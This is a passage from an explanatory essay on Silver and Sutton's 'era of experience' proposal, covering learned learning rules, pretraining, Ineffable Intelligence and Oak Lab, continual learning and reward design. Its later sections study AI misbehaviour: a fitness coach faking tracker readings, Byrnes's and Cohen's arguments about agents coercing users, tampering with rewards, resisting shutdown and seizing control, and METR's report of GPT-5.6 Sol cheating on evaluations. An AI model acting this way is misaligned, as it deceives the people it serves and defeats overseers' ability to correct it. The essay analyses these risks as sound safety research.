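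An AI trained to imitate those 600 people would have seen the best strategy only a handful of times. This is a small but clear example of the limit that Silver and Sutton attribute to human data. The players had trouble discovering the strategy, but once machines had found it, people could recognise its value and learn it. In 9 of the 15 groups that mixed people and machines, some human players in every later generation used it.

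Even AlphaGo Zero used a learning rule that people had designed. In temporal-difference learning, for example, a researcher decides how an unexpected result should change the agent's estimates. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), including Silver, let a machine find the rule in *disco rl*. They replaced the usual equations with a neural network that determines how an agent updates its policy and predictions. The network's settings are random at first, so agents that use it learn nothing useful. Many agents use the network at once, each in its own environment. The researchers measure how well the agents perform, calculate what change to the network would have improved their performance, and make that change. Over many rounds, the network's updates become better at helping agents learn.

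Oh and colleagues used 57 Atari video games to develop a rule for training agents, then used the rule unchanged to train new agents on other games. They developed a second version on 103 environments and tested both versions on three new games, including NetHack, a difficult exploration game. They found that the rules matched or outperformed the best human-designed methods on several benchmarks, and that the rules improved as more varied environments were added. The agents also learned to predict things that nobody had specified, such as when a large reward was coming.

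This result removes human knowledge from the learning rule as well as from the training examples. It is an important step for Silver and Sutton's programme, since they expect much of the progress to come from better learning algorithms. But people still made the games, decided what earned points in them and designed the process that improved the rule. The result also doesn't show how to move from games to work that has no score.

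### Is human text a good place to start?

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games and overtook the versions that had learned from them, which supports Sutton's claim that starting from human knowledge turns out badly in practice. But Silver, who led that work, also helped build AlphaProof, which started from human text. The approaches differ because a first success is harder to get when proving theorems than when playing Go.

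Patel defended pretraining for this reason, and an example shows how much it can matter. An untrained agent might solve a problem once in a billion attempts, and a pretrained one once in a hundred. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million attempts. If every attempt were at such a problem, and each agent's chance of success stayed the same, the two would compare as follows.

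| | Untrained agent | Pretrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected successes in 5.3 million attempts | 0.005 | 53,000 |
| Chance of at least one success in a group of 16 | 1 in about 60 million | About 15% |

The untrained agent would almost certainly finish training without a success, and so learn nothing from its rewards. The pretrained agent would have a correct answer to reinforce in about one group in seven, and its chances would rise as it learned. In practice the gap is often far wider, because the odds of producing a long proof from random symbols are much worse than one in a billion.

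Sutton could reply in two ways. First, an agent can begin with easier tasks. AlphaProof used simpler variants to solve problems it couldn't solve directly, and a game-playing agent can start against a weak opponent. Second, an agent can learn from more than reward, since a failed attempt can still improve its world model. Both replies weaken the case for human text in particular, because the agent could get its early progress from another source. But someone would have to supply a series of tasks leading from random symbols to advanced mathematics, and so far the language models that can write such tasks have all learned from people.

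Pretraining also has a drawback that this calculation leaves out. It makes a model less likely to try approaches that people rarely use. A model that had learned from the 600 players would rarely choose an early loss, and might need a very long time to discover that one is worthwhile. DeepSeek was similarly worried about human reasoning, but it removed only the worked examples and kept the pretraining. Human text helps most on tasks where random attempts almost never succeed, and it may do harm where people share a mistaken habit and an agent could easily find the better strategy alone.

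Patel also doubts that there is a sharp line between the two ways of learning. He suggested to Sutton that predicting the next token is reinforcement learning over a very short horizon. In a written reply in October 2025 he argued that imitation and reinforcement learning are continuous. The mathematics gives him some support. If π(answer) is the probability that a model gives to an answer, the two methods adjust its weights to increase, in their simplest forms,

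imitation: log π(a person's answer)

reinforcement learning: advantage × log π(the model's own answer)

AlphaProof brings learning from human data and learning from experience even closer together. It trains its policy to make each proof step more likely, whether the step comes from a human proof or from one of its own successful proofs.

Sutton objects to the source of the answers. He told Patel that language models learn from examples of what to do, which an agent never gets in ordinary life. When Patel mentioned school, Sutton conceded that "never" was too strong but called formal schooling an exception. He is right that the source matters, because only an agent's own attempts can contain something that no person has done. That is a reason to add experience to imitation, and AlphaProof gained from both, but it doesn't show that an agent should start without imitation.

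### The 2025 forecasts in late 2026

Mathematics is a good place to check Silver and Sutton's forecast that experience would take AI beyond human abilities, because AlphaProof was their leading example.

Progress in mathematics has been fast. Hubert and colleagues wrote that general language models had not yet managed the Mathematical Olympiad. They saw research mathematics as a considerable further step, because it calls for new concepts, whereas Olympiad problems draw on a fixed stock of known ones. By September 2025, as Patel reminded Sutton, general language models had reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. By late 2026, frontier systems that combine pretraining with heavy reinforcement learning had reached research-level mathematics.

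This supports two of Silver and Sutton's claims. Rewards based on checked results have taken systems well beyond what imitating human answers had achieved, and existing technology was a strong enough foundation. It is harder to say how much of the progress came from experience, because developers also started from better pretrained models and could use more computation on each answer.

The rest of the forecast concerns agents that learn in the physical world, for example by running their own medical experiments. Success in mathematics is weak evidence that such agents will succeed. A mathematical agent can make millions of attempts in a day and learn at once whether a formal proof is correct, but an agent testing a drug has to wait to see how patients respond. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that real-world trials could slow AI's improvement.

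The results in mathematics seem to count against Sutton's view of language models. If human text were the wrong foundation, reinforcement learning on top of it should have run into trouble early, and it has not. Sutton can answer, as he told Patel, that mathematics is a special case, or that it is too soon to tell, since the bitter lesson predicts only that general methods will win eventually. In Go, a system trained without human games overtook AlphaGo less than two years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, but no mathematics system that started without human text has yet overtaken the ones that started with it.

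## Who is building such systems, and what have they shown?

Silver and Sutton have each founded a company to pursue the ideas in their joint paper. Ineffable Intelligence, Silver's company in London, plans to train an agent in simulated worlds without human data. Oak Lab, which Sutton founded in Toronto with his former student Khurram Javed, wants to build agents that keep learning in the real world, and is first working on the learning algorithms they would need. Both companies have so far achieved much less than they plan to.

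### Ineffable Intelligence

Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that Geordie Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur and friend of Silver's, set up the company in November 2025. Silver became a director in January 2026, after leaving DeepMind. In April the company raised $1.1 billion, the largest first round of investment in European history, at a valuation of about $5.1 billion.

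In June, the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). An agent that learns without human data needs a lot of computation because it has to produce its experience as well as learn from it.

In September the company gave six new recruits the title of cofounder, four of them from DeepMind. One of these, Junhyuk Oh, led the work on learning rules discovered by machine and will now run reinforcement learning at Ineffable. Three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II. AlphaStar began by imitating human games, which makes it an awkward precedent for a company that wants to avoid human data. In *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*, Constantin (2026) saw the hires as an attempt to rebuild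 a team from before DeepMind reorganised around its Gemini language models. She also noted that the company, then ten months old, had no product.

Ineffable Intelligence calls the system it wants to build a "superlearner". *Current Portfolio*, a page by the investor EQT, says the system would discover all knowledge from its own experience, "from elementary motor skills through to profound intellectual breakthroughs". *The Superlearner*, by Index Ventures, another investor, adds that it would rediscover language, science, mathematics and technology, and then go beyond them. Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin of Sequoia Capital, which also invested, summarise the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, they describe an agent that learns "in a world built to teach it". The company has also advertised for a *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes*,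 a post listed by Fast AI Jobs.

This plan is more radical than the joint paper's, which relied on real-world experience. Ineffable is betting that a rich enough simulation can take agents beyond closed problems.

What a superlearner learns would depend heavily on what its simulated world contains. An agent surrounded by objects might learn to move, build things and make predictions. A group of agents might even invent a language to help them cooperate, but it wouldn't be English. To advise a patient or work with an engineer, a superlearner would still have to learn about people from people. The simulated world would also contain its builders' knowledge of physics and their opinions about which skills are worth learning, so the superlearner, like AlphaGo Zero, could still depend on human design even if it learned without human examples.

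On safety, Index Ventures quotes Silver as saying that the company should represent "the best of humanity, for humanity". The statement covers who should benefit, but not how the company would choose a superlearner's reward or stop one that had learned the wrong goal. EQT's summary of the mission covers only what the system should be able to do.

Some of the money is public. *On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence*, by Sriramagiri, Persson and colleagues, lists investors including the British Business Bank, which the UK government owns, and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity. *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker (en dit is zijn oplossing)*, from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, also names the British state's AI fund, alongside Nvidia and Google. It is unclear whether the government attached any safety conditions to its investment.

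### Oak Lab and the OaK design

Sutton and Javed started Oak Lab in July 2026. They left Keen Technologies, an AI company founded by the video game developer John Carmack, to take what Sutton called "a slightly different path", according to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture is a bet*. Sutton thinks deep learning, the training of large neural networks, needs new ideas and a thorough reworking. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, he called its present methods "weak and inefficient".

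Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, describes the company's long-term goal. It wants an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain, without storing or replaying past data. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with today's technology, because simply holding a trillion weights in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He expects it to become possible in five to ten years. Sutton supported the estimate by assuming that efficiency doubles every 18 months:

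improvement in 10 years = 2^(120/18) ≈ 100

On this assumption, an agent that needs 2,000 watts today would need 20 in ten years. Power use would fall only about tenfold in five years, so an agent would have to run on 200 watts today to reach 20 by then. Javed believes the right algorithm could already use less than 2,000 watts, but Oak Lab still has to develop it.

Sutton's design for the agent is called OaK, short for Options and Knowledge. An option is a way of behaving that an agent can follow until some condition is met, such as walking until it reaches a door. Sutton's abstract for *The Oak Architecture* describes an agent that learns a world model and plans with it, and whose every part keeps learning. The agent also keeps creating its own abstractions, in five steps. A delivery robot in an office might go through them as follows.

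| Step | What the agent does | The delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Construct a feature | Picks out a pattern in what it observes | "The lift door is open" |
| 2. Pose a subtask | Makes reaching that pattern a goal | Get the lift door open |
| 3. Learn an option | Finds a way of acting that achieves the goal | Go to the lift, press the button and wait |
| 4. Learn a model of the option | Learns what the option leads to | The door opens after about half a minute |
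| 5. Plan with the model | Treats the whole option as one step | Call the lift, ride to the fourth floor, deliver the parcel |

Planning a delivery one turn of the wheels at a time would take far too many steps. Once the robot has learned the option, it can compare whole routes in a few steps. Using the lift also exposes it to new situations, from which it can construct more features. Designers still set the main reward, but they don't tell the agent which features or subtasks to use. Javed compared this with elite athletes, who develop their own terms for some very specific movements and have no name for others.

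OaK is a research plan with important parts missing. *Rich Sutton's OaK Architecture Summary* (2025), a set of notes on one of his talks, lists two of them, a reliable algorithm for continual learning in deep networks and an efficient way to generate useful new features. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that no AI system learns a model and then plans with it. This goes too far, because MuZero, which Silver helped build at DeepMind, did so in board games and Atari games. Javed immediately narrowed Sutton's claim, saying that no system has done it with abstractions it discovered for itself.

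### How a network could keep learning

Neural networks that keep learning tend to fail in two ways. One is catastrophic forgetting, the damage to earlier knowledge that Sutton described to Patel. The other is loss of plasticity, in which the network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. Sutton and his colleagues demonstrated loss of plasticity by training a network on a long series of tasks, each of which required it to distinguish two kinds of image. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as that of a much simpler network.

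Sutton's remedy for forgetting is to give each weight its own step size. When a new example arrives, the network changes weight i by

change = αᵢ × correction

where the correction is the adjustment that would reduce the error on that example. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method of training neural networks, uses the same α for every weight, so one surprising example can disturb the whole network. With separate step sizes, a weight that supports an old and reliable skill might have an α of 0.0001, while one that is still learning has 0.1. The same correction would then move the first weight a thousand times less than the second.

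The step sizes have to be learned too. In 1992 Sutton published IDBD, a method that raises a weight's step size when successive corrections push the weight in the same direction and lowers it when they cancel out. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Oak Lab's algorithm, NetworkIDBD, beat standard SGD in the founders' own tests. This early result is encouraging, but SGD is a weak baseline because developers usually train large language models with more elaborate methods that already adjust the step size for each weight.

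Sutton and his colleagues published their remedy for loss of plasticity, continual backprop, in *Nature* in 2024. Ordinary backpropagation works out how each weight should change to reduce the network's error. The random starting weights give the network a variety of units (its small computing elements) to develop, but training gradually uses up that variety. Continual backprop does the same calculations but also keeps replacing a few of the least useful units with new random ones. A new unit's outgoing connections start at zero, so adding it doesn't disturb what the network already does. Ordinary training then determines whether the unit becomes useful. In the image tests, this prevented the decline.

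Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable", but his cure requires combining both remedies, which he hopes to do well over the next couple of years. The experiments with continual backprop used networks far smaller than today's language models. Javed thinks the new algorithms couldn't simply update an existing model, because a network has to learn how to learn while it acquires its knowledge. A developer would therefore have to train a large new model from scratch to find out whether the cure works at that scale.

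### Simulation or the real world?

Sutton and Javed's case for learning during use is based on the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. Javed's simplest argument is that the world contains other agents, and if two AI systems are equally complex, neither can hold a complete model of the other, let alone of everything else. So every agent has to rely on rough approximations and revise them as it moves from one part of the world to another. Sutton made the same case for learning after release in a May 2026 lecture reported in The Tech (2026).

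Simulators are also much smaller than the world, which is why Sutton and Javed object to relying on them. When Huang asked whether language-model developers could get past the limits of the internet by generating synthetic data, Sutton called the idea "just a big mistake". He said that a simulated robot won't have exactly the friction and wear of a real one, and that no program can generate data on what another person is thinking.

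Javed objected that people have to decide which synthetic data are worth generating. He asked who would generate the data if the engineers at the big laboratories all went on holiday. For a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat, experts would have to understand the problem before they could simulate it, but a drone that learned from its own flights could start without them.

Huang replied that several newer self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed answered that large teams of engineers had to keep checking those simulations against real roads and correcting them. He accepts that agents should practise in simulators, but he wants them to build their own from experience, because an agent can then correct its simulator as soon as it turns out to be wrong. This is an advantage, although the agent's own simulator would also be far simpler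 than the world.

Huang and Lin, who conducted the interview, had invested in Ineffable, but Sutton and Javed didn't direct their criticism at it. Much of the criticism still applies to the company, because someone has to design the simulated world in which an agent learns. But Silver's company has a good reply, which is that a simulation doesn't have to be accurate to teach useful skills. An agent that has learned to experiment, remember and plan in thousands of different artificial worlds might learn about the real one much faster, and it could make its early mistakes where nobody would get hurt. Silver also wants an "endlessly learning" system, according to a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. A system that kept learning after it left the simulation could correct some of the errors it had picked up there.

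The disagreement is about how much of what an agent learns in simulation carries over to the real world. A lot can carry over when engineers know which part of reality to copy, as with self-driving cars. Ineffable's aim of discovering all knowledge is far broader, and would require skills to carry over to situations its engineers hadn't anticipated.

The two companies also differ on human data. Silver's company plans to do without pretraining altogether. Although Sutton has been a harsher critic of language models than Silver, Javed told Sequoia Capital that Oak Lab has no objection to any amount of pretraining. He said the "big disagreement" is that developers don't let models learn after pretraining.

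### The large laboratories and other newcomers

The large laboratories add reinforcement learning to pretrained language models, whose weights normally stay fixed after release until the developer trains a new version. In the meantime, a model can adapt through its context window, the text it can take into account at once. Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in about 25 novels' worth, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. A model can also use retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents in a database and adds them to the prompt. Sutton doesn't think this is enough, because neither method changes the weights.

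One exception Javed gave is Cursor, a code editor whose autocomplete model gets new weights based on its users' behaviour. As he understands it, the company combines data from many users into one update, which reduces the risk of forgetting. But everyone else's habits also shape that update, which makes it harder for a programmer to teach the model something specific, so Javed would prefer each user to have a copy that learns separately.

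Ineffable and Oak Lab are among the new research companies often called neolabs. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, reports that The Economist counted 29 founded in two years, which together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released anything commercial. Core Automation, founded by Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, is also interested in continual learning. Tworek thinks that models will remain limited as long as they can't learn directly from new data, and that a company as commercial as OpenAI can no longer do the basic research this requires.

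Devotion AI Labs takes a less radical approach. It keeps an existing language model and adds a second one that continuously learns how a particular organisation works and uses that knowledge to improve the first model's prompts. Mark Girolami, the company's chief scientist, told Tech.eu (*Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI*, 2026) that current models fail to learn from an organisation's experience mainly because of how developers design and deploy them, and not necessarily because of a fundamental limit of their architecture. Javed, by contrast, thinks the missing piece is "absolutely an algorithmic gap".

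## How would such an agent get its goals, and could it game them?

A better learning algorithm would help an agent earn more reward, but someone still has to decide what earns it. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from measured consequences, and they also want users to be able to give an agent any goal they choose. These aims seem to conflict, because a heart monitor gives the same reading whether its owner wants to run a marathon or sleep better. Silver and Sutton sketch one way to reconcile the two aims and say there may be others.

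### A reward that users can adjust

Silver and Sutton list many measurements that a reward could use, including costs, sales, error rates, exam results, likes and energy consumption. To make the reward depend on the user's goal, they suggest calculating it with a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single number. The network might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, and exam results for one who is learning Spanish.

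The network may combine the signals badly, so the user also gives feedback, such as a satisfaction rating, which adjusts the reward function over time. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation because one problem sits inside another. Let w stand for the adjustable weights in the reward function, and F for the user's feedback on what the agent does. The two problems are then

lower level: π(w) = the policy that collects the most reward under weights w

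upper level: w* = the weights w that maximise F(π(w))

Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of autonomous learning, because the agent can learn from thousands of sensor readings a day while the upper level needs only an occasional rating. In practice both levels would run at once, so a new rating might change the reward while the agent was still learning to maximise the old one.

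In a footnote, Silver and Sutton describe the scheme another way. Human feedback is the agent's single overall reward, and the combination of sensor readings is an intrinsic reward, which the system constructs because pursuing it helps to earn good feedback. Similarly, a student who wants a good degree might set herself a target of 20 pages a day.

The two descriptions give the agent different incentives. In the two-level version, the agent tries to raise the step count and is not rewarded for good ratings themselves. In the footnote's version, the whole system tries to get good ratings, and coaching the user well is only one way to get them.

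Even in the two-level version, an agent that plans far ahead may have a reason to influence the ratings, because they determine how it will earn reward later. If it counts the reward it expects under future weights, it gains by steering the user towards goals that are easy to satisfy. An agent that judges the future by today's weights gains instead by keeping those weights from changing. Silver and Sutton's sketch doesn't specify which weights the agent would use.

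### A fitness coach that cheats

An invented example shows what feedback can and can't fix. Suppose the network calculates a fitness coach's daily reward as

reward = steps in thousands + 2 × hours of sleep − 0.1 × resting heart rate

With honest coaching, the user walks 9,000 steps, sleeps for 7.5 hours and has a resting heart rate of 62. The agent earns

9 + 15 − 6.2 = 17.8

Now suppose the agent could use a machine to shake the user's tracker until it showed 40,000 steps. If the sleep and heart-rate readings stayed the same, it would earn

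40 + 15 − 6.2 = 48.8

The user gets no fitter and gives a low rating. A rating alone doesn't show what went wrong, so the upper level might respond by cutting the weight on steps to 0.1, in which case cheating would still increase the agent's reward.

| Reward function | Honest coaching | Shaking the tracker | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 1 on steps | 17.8 | 48.8 | 31.0 |
| Weight of 0.1 on steps | 9.7 | 12.8 | 3.1 |
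| Weight of 0 on steps | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Weight of 1, and a penalty of 50 for shaking | 17.8 | −1.2 | −19.0 |

Shaking adds 31,000 false steps, so the agent gains 31 times the weight on steps. Because shaking has no downside for the agent here, it gains by cheating at any weight above zero. If shaking used up time that the agent needed for coaching, a small enough weight would make honest coaching the better choice.

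Feedback helps much more once the user notices the shaking, because they can report that they spent the day at a desk. The upper level can then set the weight on steps to zero, or keep the weight and penalise the cheating. This is an advantage over a fixed reward function because the designers don't have to think of tracker-shaking in advance. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of the field, similarly suggested that a reward function able to explore the environment might be much harder to fool.

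The penalty works only if the user catches the agent often enough. If the user notices the shaking with probability d, cheating earns 48.8 − 50d on average, and honest coaching earns more only when d is above 0.62. A user who checked the tracker every other day would catch the agent too rarely.

With the weight set to zero, the agent no longer has any reason to encourage walking, except where walking improves the user's sleep or heart rate. It could also start faking the sleep reading. If it got the tracker to record 12 hours of sleep, it would earn 24 − 6.2 = 17.8, the same as it originally earned by coaching honestly. The user would have to notice that faking too.

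### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, thinks this problem is much more fundamental than a faulty step count. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, his April 2025 response to Silver and Sutton, he agrees that powerful future AI will probably consist of reinforcement learning agents. But he expects their scheme to produce agents that don't care whether people live or die, and that cooperate only while it benefits them.

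In Byrnes's version of the fitness coach example, a powerful agent could raise its reward by forcing the user to exercise and preventing them from switching it off. An agent with five years to teach someone Spanish could acquire money and resources around the world in case they proved useful, or bribe or threaten whoever ran the exam. In these cases the agent understands what the user meant but earns more reward by doing something else.

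He then turns to the upper level, where he imagines a small learning system inside the reward function. It uses a "good" button and a "bad" button to set the weights on perhaps 100 measurements, such as body mass index or a company's profits. He argues that a sophisticated way of choosing the weights doesn't help if every possible setting rewards dangerous behaviour. He calls this range of settings a "100-dimensional snake pit".

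Feedback has the same problem. An agent rewarded for good ratings could pressure the user into giving them, and one rewarded for signs of happiness could manipulate people into showing more of those signs. Byrnes gives the same reply to the footnote, though he also suspects that what it describes isn't exactly equivalent to the two-level scheme.

The logic is sound, since no search can find a safe reward function in a set that doesn't contain one. The claim that every reward function in the set is dangerous is weaker. Byrnes supports it with examples and an offer to show how an agent could game any reward function someone writes down. He also admits he may have misread a vague proposal. The network Silver and Sutton describe is more flexible than a list of weights. It receives the agent's interactions with the user, so it could in principle learn to give coercion a very low score.

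Byrnes expects an addition like this to change how the agent games its reward but not stop it. A network would have to learn from examples what coercion looks like, and the agent would gain from any kind of pressure the network failed to recognise. He still thinks a safe reward function probably exists, because people can be both very capable and kind. But he says nobody knows how to write one, and that Silver and Sutton's sketch doesn't come close to one.

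His argument depends on the agent being able to plan well enough in the real world to foresee that its developers might change it or switch it off, and to prepare for this. Below that level, he expects developers to keep fixing bad behaviour as they find it, and to build increasingly impressive and profitable agents. It is a separate question whether people could still correct a more capable agent, as Silver and Sutton hope in their example of an AI that makes too many paperclips.

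Byrnes also assumes that the agent pursues long-term goals. An agent rewarded only for fitness over the next hour would have little reason to seek power, but it would also lack the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Finally, he assumes that the agent's motives come almost entirely from reinforcement learning, and that nothing in its reward function has the same effect as human social instincts. This fits an agent that learns without human data better than one that starts as a language model.

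In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that solving this problem would take an enormous amount of research. He suggested that a system that had human well-being as its overall goal and understood people's distress could change course when it began to cause harm. But it would be hard to give a system that goal, because a reward function can only measure signs of well-being.

### Would an agent interfere with its own reward?

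Byrnes argues mainly from examples. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes a more formal argument about an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. Suppose people send the agent a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something in the world. The agent has to work out what satisfied them, and may conclude that it was the sending of the reward itself. No observation can refute this, so the agent has a reason to take control of how it gets its reward.

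Researchers often call such interference wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats it as a special kind of reward hacking. A fitness coach that told its user to pace around the kitchen all evening might exploit the fact that steps are a poor measure of fitness, but the tracker would still be counting real steps. If the coach shook the tracker instead, it would be interfering with the measurement. Choosing a better measure can solve the first problem but not the second, because an agent that controls the measuring device can fake any measure.

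Michael Cohen explained the 2022 argument with a thought experiment in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview. Imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. This removes the problem of measuring the right thing, because the box is always correct. But two explanations fit everything the agent has seen so far:

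- its reward is the number on the box
- its reward is the number the camera sees

The agent can find out which is right by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, so the agent will learn that its reward depends only on the camera. From then on, improving the world is just one way to earn reward, and controlling what the camera sees is more reliable.

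The fitness example shows why a sensible agent might run such a test. Suppose the coach thinks there is a 1% chance that its reward depends on the tracker's reading and not on real steps. If it does, shaking the tracker would earn the coach an extra 31 a day, and if it doesn't, the coach loses one day's reward of 17.8.

expected cost of the test = 0.99 × 17.8 ≈ 17.6

expected gain = 0.01 × 31 × number of days = 0.31 × number of days

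If the coach cares only about the next five days, the expected gain is about 1.6, which is too small to justify the test. The test becomes worthwhile at about 57 days, and over a year the expected gain is about 113, far more than enough. Silver and Sutton want agents that plan over months or years, so their agents would have more reason than today's chatbots to run such a test.

The full argument rests on six assumptions. The main ones, as Cohen explained them, could each fail in some circumstances.

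| Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | A narrow task that needs no such hypotheses |
| It plans rationally and understands the value of finding out | An agent that its designers have deliberately built to avoid such tests |
| It doesn't consider the camera explanation far less plausible than the box explanation | A task so simple that the idea of a camera adds needless complexity |
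| Testing costs little | An agent with very few possible actions |
| It can gain lasting control over its reward | A world in which people can still stop it |

The argument doesn't apply to a chess program. "I get reward when I win" is a much simpler explanation than one that involves a computer on planet Earth, and a program that can only move pieces has almost no way to test which is right. An agent that needs to understand cameras, computers and people for its work doesn't have this protection, because the camera explanation adds little complexity to what it already knows.

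The assumption about planning need not hold either. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), an earlier paper by Cohen and Hutter, describes an agent that judges each plan by the worst outcome it considers plausible. Such an agent would see that tampering might not satisfy its operators, so it would have no reason to try it. Cohen later estimated a 40% chance that the planning assumption would fail for at least 40% of the most advanced agents built by developers who weren't trying to avoid the danger. He described his estimates as deliberately optimistic.

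The most dramatic conclusion is that the agent would try to take over the world. One of the podcast's hosts asked why it wouldn't change a line of its own code instead, which sounds much easier. Cohen replied that an agent that did only this would expect people to shut it down the next day. To keep its reward high for a million years, it would have to remove every threat, including people and comets. It would keep doing this even for tiny gains, such as reducing the chance of failure from one in a million to one in ten million.

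Unlike tampering, this last step requires an agent with enormous power, a very long horizon and nothing in its reward that counts against using up resources. An agent without these could still interfere with its reward in smaller ways, which might be harmful enough to matter.

### Do trained agents care about reward?

All of this assumes that the agent is trying to get reward, which some alignment researchers dispute. Cohen describes his exchange with them in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay he entered for a prize. By Cohen's account, they think training uses reward to strengthen whatever the agent has just been doing. An agent that has earned a lot of reward might therefore care about the things that led to it and never think about reward. The researchers also point out that people don't usually try to maximise the dopamine in their brains.

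Cohen accepts this for a chess program, which could just be trying to win at chess. But he imagines an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. When it starts a new game, it doesn't know what counts as success. To do well, it has to try things, see which ones bring reward, and do more of them, which Cohen says amounts to deliberately seeking reward. Once the agent has learned this strategy, he expects it to discover that the strategy works elsewhere too.

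He rejects the comparison with people because it treats the human brain as a pure reinforcement learner. People also have instincts, such as sexual attraction, that they don't learn from past rewards. He suspects that other instincts stop people from chasing dopamine, and an artificial agent might not have them.

Silver and Sutton's agent would be more like Cohen's video game player than like a chess program, because user feedback would keep changing the reward function and the agent would repeatedly have to work out what earned reward. But the final step of Cohen's argument is a prediction about what training would produce. An agent could learn to treat reward as evidence of what its user wants and still care more about the user's wishes than about the reward.

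The dispute also matters less for safety than it first appears. An agent that cared about high step counts but had no concept of reward would still shake the tracker. One that cared about real steps would leave the tracker alone but might force the user to walk. A fitness coach is safe only if it has learned to care about the right things, including the user's freedom to stop.

### A correct reward can still teach the wrong goal

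Silver and Sutton's agents could learn the wrong goal even from a perfect reward function, a problem called goal misgeneralisation. An agent that plans ahead has to judge its plans before it carries them out, but the reward arrives only afterwards. It therefore relies on its value function, which it has learned from past situations and which may be wrong about new ones.

Suppose a coach receives a reward that measures its users' health exactly. All its early users are healthy, and running does them good, so it learns to value running at 0.8 and swimming at 0.5. Then it gets a user with an injured knee, for whom a run has a true reward of −1. The coach recommends a run because 0.8 is still its estimate. With a step size of 0.1, its estimates for this user then change as follows:

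after one run: 0.8 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.8) = 0.62

after two runs: 0.62 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.46

The coach switches to swimming only after the second harmful run. An agent that keeps learning can therefore correct this kind of mistake, which is an advantage over a model whose weights stay fixed after release, but the user goes through two painful runs first.

Byrnes is more worried about plans that can't be undone. If an agent copies itself to computers outside its developers' control, or edits its own reward function, a low reward afterwards comes too late to stop it. An agent may also avoid experiences that would change its goals. Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though the drug would trigger the brain's reward system. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that blocks the drug's effects.

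Most people would call that a good decision, but for a developer it means that an agent could understand what its reward function rewards, prefer something else, and act to protect that preference. An agent that had learned to value running for its own sake might similarly resist an update that would teach it about the harm running can do to knees.

Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation could in theory cancel out if an agent happened to ignore exactly the actions its reward function wrongly favoured. Byrnes considers this very unlikely, so developers have to solve both problems.

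### Evidence that agents exploit their scores

Experiments show that an agent doesn't have to be very advanced to interfere with its reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on two tasks. The agents could earn reward by solving the task and by relieving an artificial need, a little like hunger. The reward for relieving the need was strictly capped, so solving the task was always the best policy. The agents still learned to relieve the need and leave the task unsolved.

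Cohen's agent tampers because it has correctly worked out that tampering will get it more reward, whereas these agents settled for an easy reward when a better one was available. Capping the reward didn't prevent this, but a modest penalty each time they reset the need did. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warned in 2016 that an agent that finds an easy source of high reward won't be inclined to stop, and that the problem may get worse with more complicated rewards and longer timescales.

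The best-documented recent case of gaming by a leading language model is GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to selected partners in June 2026. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, gave the model software tasks to measure how long a task it could complete. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test has more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day. The main result is the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

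METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses a method the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up. In some attempts, the model accessed hidden information about how its work would be judged. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it treated these attempts.

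| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

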